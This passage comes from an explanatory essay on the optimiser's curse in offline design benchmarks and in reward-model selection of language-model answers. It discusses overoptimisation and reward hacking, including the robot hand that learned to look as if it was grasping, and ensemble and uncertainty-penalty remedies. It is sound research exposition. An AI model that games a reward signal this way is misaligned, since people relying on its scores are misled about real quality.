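With the ordinary model, even the best of 128 proposals was worse than a design already in the records. The ensembles hardly helped, but COMs did about as well as the generative methods, and both found better designs than those in the records.

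The search method matters too. The search used with the ordinary model, the two ensembles and COMs raises the predicted score step by step. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, averaged 1.712 on the Ant robot using an ordinary model, far above COMs. Its results varied widely between runs, and it scored only 0.725 on D'Kitty. Still, the Ant result suggests that the cautious methods missed much better designs.

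Conservatism seems to have been a slight disadvantage on TF-Bind-8, the task of finding short DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein. In the 2021 tests, COMs scored 0.945, an ordinary model 0.977 and the mean of an ensemble 0.986. COMs trailed the ensemble by about three standard errors. This task is especially informative because laboratory measurements exist for all 65,536 possible sequences.

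Newer methods have the best average ranks over the five tasks. Qian and colleagues' own method came first among the 25, with an average rank of 3.1. It learns from sequences of gradually improving designs and uses an ensemble's disagreement to decide how closely to follow the predicted direction of improvement. A model trained to rank designs correctly came second with 4.8. The ordinary model averaged 12.0, ahead of the three generative methods, which averaged 14.0 to 16.7. The robot results therefore don't hold for design problems in general.

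### When the benchmark is also a model

Many of the proteins and DNA sequences that design methods propose have never been measured, so benchmarks score them with another fitted model, which can have false peaks of its own. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such model gave a score of 0.86 to a DNA sequence made of a single repeated letter, although the highest score in the model's data was 0.73.

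They ranked 12 design methods with several versions of these scoring models. Retraining the same DNA scoring model from different random starts moved CMA-ES between second and eighth place, and COMs between fifth and eighth. For fluorescent proteins, COMs came sixth, eighth or eleventh depending on the type of scoring model. The protein task also separated the methods poorly in the 2021 tests, where COMs, the ordinary model and the ensembles all scored 0.864.

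Such benchmarks can reward a method for finding the scoring model's errors. BootGen, a generative method, ranked first on the DNA task in all five versions, but fewer than 30 per cent of its sequences passed a basic plausibility check, which compared properties such as the mix of letters with those of recorded sequences. About 65 per cent of the COMs sequences passed, compared with fewer than 30 per cent for ordinary models and over 90 per cent for some other generative methods. Passing does not mean that a sequence would work well, because the check favours designs that resemble the data.

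The standard score is also better suited to a laboratory that can test 128 designs than to an executive who can fund only one project, because a method can score well with one excellent design and 127 failures. The score ignores the method's own predictions, so it does not measure disappointment.

### Setting the strength without new experiments

The obvious way to set a conservative objective's strength is to test the choices that result from several values. Buckman and colleagues point out that this requires the new trials the decision maker was trying to avoid.

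Trabucco and colleagues rescale the outcomes of every problem to the same range and then use a fixed τ, 0.5 for designs made of continuous quantities and 2.0 for sequences. A user can copy these values without running any trials. But they were shown to work using true scores on the benchmark, so they may not suit a very different problem. In the shop example, choosing τ means deciding how large an improvement over past results is believable, which the shop can't determine from its sales records alone.

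Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their lower bound falls as the amount of data grows, so a user with more data could be less cautious. Buckman and colleagues reply that a principled rule for lowering α would need an estimate of uncertainty, and that anyone with such an estimate might as well use it as the penalty.

*Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* trains a model to represent new designs similarly to recorded ones, which limits how far the search can move from the data. The paper uses the same idea to derive tuning rules that need no new trials, and reports that they work well in practice.

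For series of decisions, *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes TOReL, a tuning method that uses only existing data. The paper tests it on four algorithms, including MOPO, MOReL and ReBRAC, and compares it with a search that tries settings in the real environment. The results of ReBRAC, which keeps the policy close to past data, varied so much between settings that the search needed many real trials to find good settings reliably.

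## Does the curse arise when a reward model picks a language model's answers?

A language model can give many different answers to the same question, because it picks each word partly at random. In *best-of-N* selection, a developer generates N answers and keeps the one that scores highest on a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much people would approve of an answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers for which people have said which one they prefer. The training fits the scores to

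chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A lead of 1 therefore means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

Best-of-N applies the greedy rule to N noisy estimates, so the curse arises and the winning answer is usually worse than its score suggests. Developers face the same problem when they use reward models in reinforcement learning, where they adjust the language model itself until its answers score higher.

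### Why quality can rise and then fall

The answers differ in quality, so a larger N gives the developer better answers to choose from as well as larger errors. Suppose the true quality of the answers and the reward model's errors are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. On average, half of the winning score then reflects true quality. With 100 answers, the winner has an average score of 3.55 and an average true quality of 1.77, and both keep growing with N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that independent normal errors cannot make true quality fall as the score rises.

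Quality can fall if a few strange answers get very high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth −2 but scores 8, and the rest are as before.

| N | Score, normal errors only | True quality | Score, with strange answers | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.00 | −2.00 |

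A set of 100 answers seldom contains a strange one, but a set of 10,000 almost always does, and the reward model picks it. The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who looked only at the score would not notice the decline in quality. Researchers call this decline *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*.

An uncertainty penalty based on standard errors would change nothing in the first case, because every score is equally uncertain. It would help in the second case only if the developer's measure of uncertainty were high for the strange answers.

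### Measuring the decline

Having people judge thousands of answers to every question would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then selected answers with a smaller model and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

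They measured the amount of selection by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. For best-of-N they took this divergence to be ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. Two curves fitted the gain in true quality:

gain from best-of-N = d × (α − β × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × ln d)

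Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

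Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps.

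These experiments used models from 2022. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used larger models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and gives a clearer account of the role of data. It trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found, for each one, the N up to 8,192 that gave the highest true quality. This peak quality rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, matching the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact formula is uncertain, but peak quality clearly grew much more slowly than the amount of data.

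They also derive a limit for a simplified case where the answers' true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so no selection method, penalised or not, can do better on average than the best of 2M draws. Real reward models learn about new answers from similar ones, so the limit may not apply to them. Still, it suggests that a penalty can prevent a decline without making up for a lack of data.

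### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They scored each answer by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some tests they reversed 25 per cent of the gold model's labels, because human judges often disagree.

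With correct labels, quality did not decline under any of the three scores, even with 12,500 answers. All three improved final quality by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. With reversed labels, the improvement was up to about 75 per cent, but using the mean eventually led to a decline in quality, while using the other two scores did not. Averaging therefore probably accounts for much of the gain, and the penalty mattered most when the labels were noisy.

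In reinforcement learning, the uncertainty penalty reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model solved the problem with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty for departing from the original model had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preferences for two of their three tasks and compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, all five reward models started from the same pretrained language model; in the other, each started from its own separately pretrained model, which takes far more compute. The reward models were all about equally accurate on held-out data, but when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than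 half the time.

The separately pretrained ensembles worked better. On a task of summarising online posts, a larger reward model scored the summary they selected above one from the original language model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. These ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. Subtracting a standard deviation made little difference, and the mean was usually the best score or close to it. The penalised scores did slightly better only for smaller reward models on the summarising task.

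Using an ensemble of five reward models did not remove the errors that all five shared. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the aim was factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble scored these habits highly, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement between the models.

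The two studies' results may differ because random label errors affect each model somewhat differently, while a real but slight preference for length biases them all in the same direction. Coste and colleagues' result is good evidence that ensembles help with noisy labels, but weaker evidence that they help with human preferences, which can contain patterns that every model exaggerates.

Later researchers have looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including a shared network with several output layers and a single model made by averaging the weights of others.

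### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a penalty that needs only one reward model. They take the numbers that the reward model computes internally for an answer, and train a small second network to predict them. The training uses ordinary answers from the language model, so the second network should predict badly when an answer is unusual. Its squared error serves as the measure of uncertainty:

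cautious score = reward score − λ × squared prediction error

The test used a 3-billion-parameter language model and three sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems, MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers varied reasoning tasks. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N for each method and then at N = 512.

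| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the uncertainty penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the reward model chose among N = 512 answers. The gain was 3.3 points over reward-only selection at its best N, so a developer who could find that N would get most of the improvement without the penalty.

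The other two columns show that ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar answer worked better than combining the score with familiarity. The score was therefore making the choice worse, so the penalty was doing more than correcting a useful estimate for its uncertainty.

Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu, Wu and Block, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer had also ignored the instruction on how to write the final number. Penalising unusual answers favours those that follow such instructions, which could raise measured accuracy without improving the reasoning.

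Results depended on what the second network predicted. Having it predict the outputs of a random network, a common way to detect unfamiliar cases, gave at most 74.9 per cent on GSM8K at N = 512. More elaborate versions of the second network predicted the reward model's internal numbers more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because their predictions were also accurate for unusual answers.

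### What the theorem covers

Yu, Wu and Block also prove that their penalty helps in a simplified case. Each answer has relevant features, which determine its quality, and irrelevant ones, which the reward model wrongly counts. If both contribute equally to the variation in scores, the case is the same as the earlier example with normal errors. Choosing by reward alone then achieves 71 per cent of the best available quality, however many answers there are. With 100 answers, that is 1.77 out of 2.51.

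Now suppose the penalty equals the size of the irrelevant part. If that part had raised an answer's score, the penalty cancels the increase and leaves the true quality. If it had lowered the score, the penalty lowers it further. About 50 of the 100 answers then have accurate scores, and the rest have scores that are too low. The chosen answer must be at least as good as the best of those 50, whose quality averages about 2.2. This penalty can change the ranking even though the errors have the same standard deviation for every answer, because it depends on how unusual each answer is.

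In general, the shortfall from the best answer stays below a fixed limit as N grows, so it becomes negligible compared with the best available quality. But quality also rises with N under the reward-only rule, so the theorem does not explain the declines in the experiments. The proof also assumes that the second network trains on answers with no irrelevant features, but the real network trained on ordinary answers, which presumably have some.

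Other researchers have tried keeping the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original one. Yu, Wu and Block report that a 2025 method of this kind by Huang and colleagues prevents the decline but rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and that a similar method by Khalaf and colleagues improved little on ordinary best-of-N. Yu, Wu and Block developed a competing method, but their explanation is plausible: keeping the whole distribution close to the original restricts all unusual answers, including the good ones.

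### Pessimism without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The problem still arises without the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, when another language model judges quality.

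Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, add an ensemble to DPO. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains one version of the language model on each. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any version assigns to it, and rescales these so that they add up to 1. (The full method also includes a correction factor for each version.)

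Suppose one version gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probabilities for each answer are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. B is now the most likely answer, although neither version ranked it first, because both gave it a probability of at least 0.3.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, much like the penalised rule for simple choices. Their proof covers only problems with a limited number of possible questions and answers. The data required grow with the square of the number of answers, so the proof gives no practical guarantee for a real language model.

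In tests on several language models, ordinary DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO improved and then levelled off. The next table compares PEPO with two other cautious versions of DPO. It shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with standard errors, after the best number of passes for each method.

| Language model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised training |
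|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χ²PO penalises departures from the original language model. That is a poor measure of uncertainty when other models wrote the answers in the data, as they did here. In a small simulation, the best of three actions made up 93 per cent of the data, but the original policy almost never chose it. χ²PO treated this action as uncertain and avoided it, while PEPO found it.

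These results support using disagreement instead of distance from the original model. They don't show how much taking the lowest probability helps, because the comparison doesn't include an average of the same versions. Two versions were enough for the models with 7 billion parameters, and adding more eventually made the results worse because each version had less data.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

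An uncertainty penalty addresses doubt about how people would judge an answer. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from a second problem, where the judgements themselves fail to match what people want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Suppose people's approval of an answer is the sum of its quality and its charm, which are independent and vary equally. With unlimited data, a reward model could predict approval perfectly. The highest-scoring of 100 answers would then have an approval of 3.55 and a quality of 1.77, as in the first example with random errors. More comparisons would have reduced those random errors, but more comparisons from the same people would not change this result. Every model in an ensemble would agree, so a penalty on their disagreement would be zero for every answer.

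Experiments with a gold model cannot detect this problem, because the same model provides the labels and judges the result. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, one trained on the same preference data as the reward models and one that was not. The second judge's scores showed a larger decline after reinforcement learning. A judge trained on the same preferences can share the reward model's errors, just as a second ridge regression confirmed the first one's false gain in the agency example.

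The tests by Yu, Wu and Block involve both problems because they used a reward model trained on people's preferences to look for correct answers. Their penalty helped because many of the appealing but wrong answers were also unusual. If such answers were common, the second network would predict them well and the penalty would hardly affect them. The developer would then need a score that measures correctness, for example by checking the calculations.
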